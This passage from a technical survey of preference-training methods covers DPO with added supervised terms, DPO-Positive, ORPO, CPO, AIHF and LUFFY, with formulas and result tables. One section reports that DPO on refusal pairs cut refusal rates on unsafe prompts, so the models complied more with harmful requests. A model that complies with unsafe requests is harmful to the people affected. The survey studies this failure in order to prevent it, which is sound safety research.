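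It can be positive as long as the reference model still differs from the demonstrators. But the usual first step is SFT on the same demonstrations, which shrinks the first term and leaves less room for the demonstrations' probability to rise.

### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings at every token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected one:

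$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses. Researchers tested this by sorting the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score and training models on groups of 512. Groups with higher scores had larger falls, in exactly the predicted order, while the log-probability rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

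In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Nearly all hidden embeddings have positive inner products with each other, so extra tokens in the rejected response add to the first term. If a model writes longer responses than its demonstrators, it would produce many such pairs.

The most worrying result is that DPO meant only to teach refusal can make a model refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe prompts. A judge model ranked refusals above other responses, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. As with "No" and "Never", the two responses were so alike that training shifted probability to their opposite, which here was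 complying with the request.

Adding a supervised term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. The researchers didn't test whether this filtering also works for general instruction following, where they suspect displacement is often benign.

### How much the supervised term can correct

Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the supervised term always pushes the chosen response's probability upwards. Whether the push is large enough depends on how strongly lowering the rejected response drags the chosen one down. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $w = \beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ be the weight that DPO gives the pair. For small training steps, their result implies that the chosen response gains probability as long as

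$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l \rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} \;<\; 1 + \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The left side measures the drag. It can exceed 1 when the responses are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient. Here $\alpha$ applies to the summed log-probability, so a term averaged over 100 tokens with weight 0.2 has $\alpha = 0.2/100 = 0.002$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the largest drag that the loss can withstand is as follows:

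| Supervised term | At the start (margin 0) | Later (margin 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Weight 0.2, averaged per token | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| Weight 0.2, summed | 5 | 112 |

The averaged term has little effect at the start, when DPO's push is strongest, but it becomes useful later because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows and the supervised term's doesn't. The summed term can offset much more drag, but its push on the chosen response is four times DPO's at the start and more than a hundred times DPO's later. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes this imbalance its main objection. If the supervised term is weighted heavily enough to correct DPO fully, it dominates the update and the preference loss contributes little.

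If the rejected response is a random sample from the current model, $g_l$ averages to zero, and so does the drag. This no longer holds once the model has moved away from the version that generated the samples, which may be why *SPACE* still found that demonstrations lost probability during a round of SPIN. It also doesn't hold when a judge rejects the worse of two samples, as in the refusal experiment.

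*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the weight on the supervised loss as the Lagrange multiplier in a constrained problem: minimise the DPO loss while keeping the chosen responses' log-probability above some minimum. A developer who fixes the weight doesn't know which minimum it corresponds to, so it makes sense to track the chosen log-probability during training.

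### DPO-Positive

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, which corrects only an actual fall. As Razin and colleagues describe it, the loss gives extra weight to the chosen response's log-probability when this is below its initial value. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log ratios of the two responses to the reference model, which is also the starting model, the margin becomes

$$\beta\big(\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)\big)$$

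In the 100-token example, $\rho_w$ is −10 and $\rho_l$ is −50. With $\lambda = 5$, the margin is −1 instead of 4, and the loss is 1.31, higher than before training. Once the chosen response's probability falls below its starting value, the loss can offset a drag of up to $1 + \lambda$, whatever the margin. While the probability stays above that value, DPO-Positive is the same as DPO and adds no extra pressure to imitate the chosen response.

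### Reasoning problems

The supervised term has had its clearest success in mathematics. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) has a model write several solutions to each problem, checks the final answers, and pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones. It then trains the model on these pairs using DPO plus a supervised term, and repeats the process with the new model. Over the iterations, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, compared with 70.7% for a majority vote over several answers from the original model.

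Without the supervised term, DPO on the same pairs was less accurate, and the correct solutions became less probable during training. With the term, the correct solutions became more probable and the incorrect ones less so. SFT alone also did much worse than the combination, and running SFT before DPO did not give the same benefit as keeping the term in the loss.

Razin and colleagues offer the better reason for adding a supervised loss here. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so when a correct solution loses probability, almost all of it goes to wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests instead that DPO alone teaches a model to tell good solutions from bad ones but not to write them, because the chosen solution may be very different from what the model would write. That can't be the main reason here, since the model wrote the chosen solutions itself.

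### Losses without a reference model

Some methods drop the reference model and rely on the supervised term to keep the policy close to sensible text. *ORPO* (2024) also merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and let its odds be $p_\theta/(1 - p_\theta)$. As *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, the loss is

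$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The ORPO paper uses odds rather than probabilities because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. Suppose the chosen response has $p = 0.5$ and the target ratio is 9. The rejected response would have to fall to 0.056 for a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.1 for a ratio of odds. This advantage depends on averaging over tokens, because the probability of a whole response is so close to zero that its odds and its probability are practically equal.

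In the 100-token example, the supervised part of ORPO's loss rises by 0.1 and the preference part falls by $0.24\lambda$, so the total falls only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.4. For smaller $\lambda$, ORPO is mainly SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected response.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a similar loss, CPO, for machine translation. *InPars+* (2025) explains that each training example contains three translations of a sentence: a human reference, one by a teacher such as GPT-4 and one by the student. An automatic metric decides which translations to prefer, so the human reference isn't always the chosen response. In place of the reference model, CPO uses a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability and therefore cancels out of the margin:

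$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) + \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

CPO's supervised term trains the model to assign high probability to the chosen translations, which discourages lowering the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected translations. T-SPIN removes the reference model in the same way as CPO but has no supervised term, so it depends more on stopping training early.

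### Llama 3

In the DPO stage of Llama 3, Meta kept the reference model and added a supervised term with a weight of 0.2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the term was meant to preserve the desired formatting and keep the log-probability of the chosen responses from falling.

Meta also left formatting tokens, such as those that end a response, out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta observed that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. DRIFT removes shared tokens from SPIN's loss for a similar reason, but Meta removed only the formatting tokens.

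### A guard against an uncertain reward

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the supervised term from a more general problem. A learned reward is unreliable on unfamiliar text, so a policy that maximises it will favour responses whose reward is mistakenly high.

Their solution is to be pessimistic. For every policy, imagine the reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to some baseline, and choose the policy that does best under these conditions:

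$$\max_\pi \min_r \;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[r(x, y_0)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The supervised term then follows in three steps:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a given reward. The best response is the exact solution $\pi^*$ behind DPO, and its reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta \log Z(x)$.
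2. The expression in brackets is now the average of $\beta \log Z(x) - r(x, y_0)$. By DPO's formula for the reward, this equals $-\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y_0 \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)\big)$.
3. Replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and drop the part that doesn't depend on it. What remains is the DPO loss plus $-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\right]$.

This is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. If these are the chosen responses, it becomes the supervised term with $\alpha = \eta\beta$. In the earlier toy case, DPO could give most of the probability to a response outside the data. Minimizing the combined loss instead gives all of the probability to the chosen response.

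Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's average quality trails that of any competing policy by an amount that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for a true reward between 0 and $R$, and the set of rewards under consideration includes it.
- The comparisons cover the kinds of responses that the competing policy and the baseline give. They needn't cover bad responses.
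- The set of rewards is compact and nearly convex, which allows the swap in step 1. Linear rewards can satisfy this, but nothing guarantees it for a neural network.
- Training finds the exact minimum.

Automatically labelled demonstrations violate the first condition, because their labels record who wrote each response. The bound also has very large constants, including the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$. Even with the most favourable values for everything else, the bound would rule nothing out without over seven million comparisons. The theorem is better read as a reason for the term's form and for reducing $\eta$ as comparisons accumulate, since the recommended $\eta$ shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$.

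The experiments compared DPO with and without the supervised term on two 7-billion-parameter models.

| Starting model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | None | 5.09 | 7.19% |
| | DPO | 7.28 | 21.15% |
| | DPO with supervised term | 7.38 | 23.28% |
| Gemma-7B after SFT | None | 7.27 | 8.35% |
| | DPO | 7.69 | 15.36% |
| | DPO with supervised term | 7.92 | 15.51% |

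The gains are consistent but small compared with those from DPO itself. In direct comparisons on 150 prompts from the same source as the training data, GPT-4 preferred the models with the supervised term 56% and 54% of the time, margins that could be due to chance.

These runs applied a weight of $\eta = 0.005$ to the chosen response's log-probability. If the code follows the formula, the supervised loss initially pushes only 1% as hard as DPO, yet the chosen responses kept a noticeably higher probability than with DPO alone. In a separate test on Gemma, which used a per-token average and a weight of 0.2, GSM8K accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% before either kind of training. Scores on the harder ARC questions and on the standard version of MBPP, a programming test, were about the same as with DPO.

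### When the supervised term hurts

DPO only requires the chosen response to be better than the rejected one. A supervised term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, so that response must also be good enough to imitate. In the earlier example, DPO with a weaker model's answers as the chosen responses raised a student's accuracy from 80% to 86%, whereas SFT on those answers would lower it to 70%. Adding a supervised term moves the accuracy from 86% towards 70%, and a larger weight moves it further. The term also directly counteracts APO-down, which is designed to lower the chosen response's probability.

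Chosen responses that are very unlike the model's own writing carry a different risk. The supervised term pushes up each token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so the push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%. It therefore acts mostly on the wording least familiar to the model, whether or not that wording matters. DPO pushes up the same tokens, but its push weakens as the margin between chosen and rejected responses grows. With only a few demonstrations, as in DITTO, a push that didn't weaken in this way would also lead the model to memorise them.

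But distance alone isn't a reason to leave out the supervised term. In experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, SFT on GPT-4-turbo's unrelated answers helped the student, while DPO on the same answers hurt it. If the chosen responses are good, the supervised term may help more than the preference term.

The best weight in the 2026 test was 0.03, which suggests that a small supervised loss is enough for ordinary chat. If the chosen responses are sound, a larger weight is easier to justify for mathematics or refusals, where shifting probability away from those responses does more damage.

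If they aren't, a developer can instead weaken the push on the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* proposes such a method and reports that it markedly reduces the squeezing effect. Halving the push doubles the drag that DPO can withstand, from 1 to 2, without training the model to imitate anything.

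## Training on demonstrations and human comparisons together

Many developers have demonstrations for some prompts and human-labelled comparisons for others. They usually run SFT on the demonstrations and then train on the comparisons, using either DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. But the preference stage can undo part of what the model learned in SFT, and the reward model isn't trained on the demonstrations. InstructGPT's reward model used them only to set the zero point of the reward scale.

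### Forgetting between stages

The reference model is supposed to guard against forgetting. In the exact solution behind DPO, two responses with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had after SFT. But the DPO loss measures log ratios only on the responses in the comparisons. If the demonstrations are about programming and the comparisons are about casual conversation, the loss doesn't measure changes in the programs the model writes. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting.

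Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, the SFT loss is $\theta^2$ and the preference loss is $(\theta - 2)^2$. A long preference stage after SFT ends at $\theta = 2$, regardless of where SFT ended, and the two losses total 4. Reversing the order gives $\theta = 0$ and the same total. Training on the sum of the losses gives $\theta = 1$ and a total of 2. Stopping the second stage halfway between the two minima would also give $\theta = 1$, but in a model with billions of parameters, the path from one minimum to the other may not pass through the best compromise.

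Fernando and colleagues prove that longer training doesn't always close this gap. Their theorem concerns a simplified model with fixed features, trained with DPO and then SFT, as happens when someone fine-tunes an aligned model on new demonstrations. For some datasets, a weighted sum of the two losses stays a constant distance above its minimum, regardless of the weights or how long each stage runs. The proof constructs such datasets, so it doesn't show how common they are. The theorem also doesn't cover the more common order, in which SFT comes first.

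### PPO-ptx

OpenAI ran into a related problem with InstructGPT. After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues responded with PPO-ptx, which adds the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

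Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8. The extra term recovered much of the lost performance and lowered the reward only slightly. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward and still didn't recover all of the lost performance. PPO-ptx protects what the model learned in pretraining rather than in SFT, but a developer could use demonstrations for $z$ instead of pretraining text.

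### Summing or alternating the losses

The same idea works with DPO. Fernando and colleagues write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

Unlike a supervised term on the chosen responses, the SFT loss here uses its own prompts and demonstrations. They compare three ways of minimising the sum:

- Mix computes both losses at every step and adds them.
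- ALRIGHT chooses one loss at random for each step, DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise. Its average gradient is the gradient of the sum, and in the simplified model its distance from the minimum shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.
- MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further above its own best value, after weighting by $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. Estimating the two best values takes two extra training runs, though a developer can reuse them for other values of $\lambda$.

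Mix took over 50% longer than sequential training in tests with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fernando and colleagues attribute the extra time to the memory needed to hold the computations for both losses. A program can avoid holding both at once by computing one gradient, freeing the memory and then adding the other, as OpenAI did for PPO-ptx, but each step would still process two batches.

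The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset and on demonstrations written by GPT-4. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the models' answers with responses from the HH test set. The ratios in the table are SFT to DPO.

| Method | Win rate, 3:1 | Win rate, 1:1 | Win rate, 1:3 | MMLU, 3:1 | MMLU, 1:1 | MMLU, 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
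| Mix | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

All three joint methods beat sequential training by at least 18 points on win rate. The MMLU results are much less clear. ALRIGHT at 1:1 and MAXRIGHT at 3:1 scored below the sequential model, although Fernando and colleagues claim a consistent improvement. MMLU also tests knowledge, so it is weak evidence of whether the model still writes like the demonstrations.

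Another possible remedy is to average the weights of the models from before and after preference training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists this alongside joint training, but merging two models didn't work in the paper's test.

### Fitting one reward to both datasets

Summing the losses reduces forgetting but still doesn't use the demonstrations to learn a reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, do this with a method called AIHF. It combines the objective of RFT, which learns a reward from demonstrations alone, with the usual reward-model loss:

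$$\max_\phi \;\; w_1\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

As in RFT, $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$ under a KL penalty. The reward therefore has to predict the human labels and also lead to a policy that makes the demonstrations probable. Setting $w_1 = 0$ gives the standard reward model. Training repeats three steps:

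1. Improve the policy against the current reward, for example with PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration, a response from the updated policy and a human comparison.
3. Update the reward model to widen the gap between the demonstration and the policy's response, and between the chosen and rejected responses in the comparison.

In step 3, a human comparison's weight shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 at a margin of 4, while the demonstration's weight stays at $w_1$. With $w_1 = 1$, a demonstration counts twice as much as a human comparison at the start and about 56 times as much at a margin of 4. Zeng and colleagues describe a version that uses the logistic loss for both kinds of pair, so both weights shrink.

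### Averaging evidence or multiplying it

Li and colleagues use a small example to explain why learning one reward from both kinds of data might be better than training in two stages. Suppose two responses are equally good. Each appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations, but in ten human comparisons the first wins six times by chance. The sequential method multiplies the SFT model's even odds by the comparisons' odds of 6 to 4, so with $\beta = 1$ it gives the first response a probability of 60%. The joint method pools the counts and gives it (50 + 6)/(100 + 10), or 51%, which is closer to the true 50%.

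The two methods also differ when the datasets agree. If the first response appears in 60% of the demonstrations and wins 60% of the comparisons, pooling leaves its probability at 60%, while multiplying the odds raises it to 69%. Pooling is right for estimating how often people would choose each response. But if 60% of people prefer one answer, a developer may want the model to give that answer more than 60% of the time. The example shows that joint fitting reduces noise, but it doesn't show that joint fitting always has the better target.

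### Results for AIHF

The clearest gains came with few comparisons. Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on 10,000 demonstrations and scored it with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, AIHF scored 1.17, versus 0.71 for standard reinforcement learning from comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised the standard method's score to 0.90 but AIHF's only to 1.19.

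AIHF had another advantage in their simulations of HalfCheetah, a running robot. The demonstrations earned 11,635 points on average, while the preferred runs in the comparisons earned 9,434 and the others 7,226. The training data for a reward model built from those comparisons therefore has no examples as good as the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with that reward failed to improve on a policy that already imitated the demonstrations, whereas AIHF did much better starting from a random policy.

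The larger experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. It used about 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The researchers' hardware couldn't run PPO at this size, so they used the reward model to pick the best and worst of several policy responses, then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. They also tested two simpler methods that don't need a separate reward model. Direct AIHF adds an SFT loss on demonstrations to a DPO loss on comparisons, and Self-Play AIHF replaces the SFT loss with one like SPIN's.

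| Method | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.46 | 42.96 | 62.76 |
| SPIN | 60.35 | 43.66 | 63.69 |
| DPO | 63.19 | 53.17 | 65.19 |
| Direct AIHF | 64.29 | 60.03 | 65.14 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 64.50 | 58.29 | 65.74 |
| AIHF | 64.75 | 58.38 | 66.02 |

Direct AIHF's lead over DPO comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and the demonstrations probably don't explain it. The result in the table used a weight of $w_1 = 0.0001$ on the supervised term. If $\beta = 0.1$, DPO initially gives the log-probability gradient of a chosen response 500 times the weight that the supervised term gives a demonstration's. Larger values of $w_1$ gave lower averages, 63.80 at 0.001 and 63.46 at 0.01. The evidence for full AIHF is stronger, since it also leads DPO by 0.8 points on the other five benchmarks.

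The reward models show a similarly narrow gain. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, adding demonstrations raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy on both chat categories fell slightly.

### When generated pairs outnumber human labels

A developer can generate pairs of demonstrations and model samples almost without limit, so these pairs can easily greatly outnumber the human comparisons. For example, if a developer pairs each of 1,000 demonstrations with ten samples and also collects 2,000 human comparisons, the generated pairs make up 10,000 of the 12,000 comparisons, or 83%.

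The weight given to each generated pair relative to a human label matters when the two sources disagree. Suppose we fit a reward to both sources, and its only feature is which response is shorter. People prefer the shorter response in 70% of the human comparisons, but the demonstration is longer than the sample in 80% of the generated pairs.

| Weight of each generated pair | Total weight of generated pairs | Weighted share won by the shorter response | Reward for being shorter |
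|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 28% | −0.93 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 53% | +0.13 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 65% | +0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 70% | +0.85 |

When every example has equal weight, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher, although most people in the comparisons preferred shorter ones. It still does so when the two datasets have equal total weight, as in the second row.

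A weight of 0.1 is a sensible default, because ten samples for one demonstration are not ten independent judgments. Each demonstration then counts as much as one human label, and drawing more samples reduces noise in the estimate without giving the demonstrations more influence. The AIHF objective does this automatically by averaging within each dataset. If $w_1$ is the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons, it equals 0.5 in this example, however many samples the developer draws. A lower weight makes sense if the human labels are more reliable than the assumption that demonstrations are better than the model's samples.

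The balance between automatic and human comparisons can also shift during training. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, all the automatic comparisons came at the start. Their share shrank as new labels arrived, so the demonstrations guided the agent most early in training.

### Expert solutions in reinforcement learning

Recent work on reasoning makes a similar shift, but its rewards come from a program that checks answers instead of from human comparisons. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduces LUFFY, which adds solutions from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to the model's own attempts in GRPO. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which uses LUFFY as a baseline, groups one expert solution with seven of the model's own. A solution's weight, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

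If a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the weight of a correct expert solution depends on how well the model is already doing:

| Model's own correct solutions, out of seven | Advantage of the expert solution | Expert's share of the positive weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 20% |
| 7 | 0 | – |

When the model can't solve a problem, all its attempts get the same reward, so they give GRPO no signal on their own. Adding the expert solution provides a signal, and the solution's influence shrinks as the model succeeds, without a set schedule. This is an advantage over a fixed $w_1$, which gives the demonstrations the same weight however good the model becomes.

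LUFFY also reweights individual tokens. Its basic objective maximizes an expert token's probability $u$ rather than its log-probability, so the gradient with respect to the log-probability is proportional to $u$, and unlikely tokens get little training signal. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), LUFFY replaces $u$ with $u/(u + \kappa)$, with $\kappa = 0.1$, to strengthen the signal from unlikely but important tokens. If $u$ is the model's probability for the token, the gradient becomes $\kappa u/(u + \kappa)^2$, which is largest at $u = \kappa$. *Reuse your FLOPs* tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for $\kappa$ and also chose 0.1.

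CHORD, another method from 2025, keeps SFT and GRPO as separate losses and lowers the weight of SFT as training proceeds. One version also multiplies each expert token's SFT loss by $u(1 - u)$. The table compares the resulting pushes on an expert token's probability, leaving out any weight applied to the whole solution.

| Token's probability | SFT | LUFFY without the change | LUFFY | CHORD with token weights |
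|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

LUFFY and CHORD both give little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. They differ on very unlikely tokens, which may carry a new idea or just the expert's unfamiliar wording. LUFFY gives a token with a probability of 1% about eight times the weight that CHORD does.

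### When to combine the datasets

Joint training is most useful when the demonstrations and comparisons cover different prompts, because a separate preference stage can then damage skills that the comparisons don't cover. Alternating SFT and DPO batches is the easiest way to try it, since it needs no new model and adds little computation. Fitting one reward to both datasets takes more computation, but is worth considering when comparisons are scarce or all their responses are worse than the demonstrations.

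Separate stages can work about as well as joint training when comparisons are plentiful and the model has already learned from the demonstrations. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, DPO after SFT matched Direct AIHF on five of the six benchmarks taken together. Separate stages are also easier to maintain, because a developer can collect new comparisons and repeat the preference stage without repeating SFT. The developer could score the model on held-out demonstrations before and after the preference stage to see whether it forgets enough to justify joint training.

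## When the model's outputs are better than the demonstrations

Combining demonstrations with human comparisons helps only while the demonstrations are worth imitating. Once the model writes better responses than the demonstrators, the label that automatically prefers the demonstration is often wrong, and training on a wrong label lowers the probability of the better response.

Wrong labels become more common as the model improves. Suppose demonstrators answer 70% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. The table covers the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct.

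| Model's accuracy | Only the demonstration is correct | Only the sample is correct | Share of these pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 9% | 16% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 30% |
| 70% | 21% | 21% | 50% |
| 90% | 7% | 27% | 79% |

SFT on the same demonstrations would also pull a 90% model towards 70%, but a preference loss gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks against their labels. If the model has a margin of 4 on a correctly labelled pair and −2 on one whose label is reversed, the weights are 0.018 and 0.88. The reversed pair gets 49 times the weight, so a few wrong labels can dominate the later updates.

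### SPIN's ceiling

To get past the ceiling that SPIN's fixed target puts on performance, Chen and colleagues suggest a target that changes over time.

SPIN also makes a model worse if it starts out better than the demonstrators, so the word "ceiling" understates the problem. Its exact update lowers the probability of any response whose density ratio is low enough, including a correct answer that the model gives more often than the demonstrators do. The table shows a model's accuracy after one exact round when the demonstrators are right 70% of the time.

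| $\lambda$ | Model starts at 50% | Model starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 82% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, both models overshoot the demonstrators' accuracy, so the weaker model ends up more accurate than the demonstrators and the stronger model far less accurate. Another exact round would undo both changes. Real training moves the models in the same direction, but not as far.

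Li and colleagues proposed SPIF partly because the implicit reward might overfit to tied or reversed pairs, though they argue for this risk rather than measure it. SPIF's bounded reward limits how strongly the model can respond to such a pair, but it doesn't correct the label. For the model with 90% accuracy, SPIF's optimal reward is $-0.125R$ for a correct answer and $+0.5R$ for a wrong one. Wrong answers score higher because demonstrators give them three times as often as the model does.

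### Summaries that beat their references

The clearest early evidence of reversed pairs comes from summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations, called references, were the posters' own summaries. After SFT on these, they used human comparisons and PPO, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT.

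Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons, the figure was about 65% even after the researchers controlled for length. Judges gave 45% of this larger model's summaries a score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from an SFT model of the same size.

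If a developer had labelled every reference summary as preferred to the 6.7-billion-parameter model's, the judges would have disagreed with about two thirds of the labels. For the large SFT model, they would still have disagreed with 43%.

These percentages are only a rough guide to self-play. Judging summaries is noisy, and the researchers agreed with one another just 73% of the time. They also generated the summaries at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token, because this gave better results than random sampling. Self-play usually trains on random samples, so fewer of its pairs would be reversed.

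In one post, a 20-year-old is nervous and excited about his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. The reference calls it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship" and says he is terrified. The model trained on comparisons writes that it is his first ever date and he is a bit nervous and excited, which is closer to the post.

Stiennon and colleagues found similar problems with the reference summaries in CNN/DM, a dataset of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page about the same project, reports that the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which had been fine-tuned only on Reddit posts, also scored above these references when length was controlled.

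Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) looked at the references more closely in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They took 100 articles each from CNN/DM and XSUM, a dataset of BBC news, and had three crowdworkers rate every summary. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that the article supports, and the other two ratings are out of 5. These are the results for XSUM.

| Source of the summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
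|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on references | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references in the prompt | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

Instruct Davinci, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, was far more faithful than the references. Adding five references to its prompt made its outputs less faithful, though slightly more coherent. This did not change the model's weights, but it shows how a good model can pick up the faults of its examples.

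The references were poor because nobody had written them as summaries for this purpose. XSUM uses the bold sentences at the top of each BBC article, and CNN/DM uses the bullet points that accompany an article. An opening sentence can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, which probably explains many of the unfaithful references.

Zhang and colleagues closed most of the gap by paying freelance writers to summarise some of the articles. Readers rated these summaries about as highly as Instruct Davinci's, but individual readers consistently favoured either the writers' summaries or the model's. Labelling the writers' summaries as preferred would therefore be wrong for some readers, however carefully the developer chose the writers.

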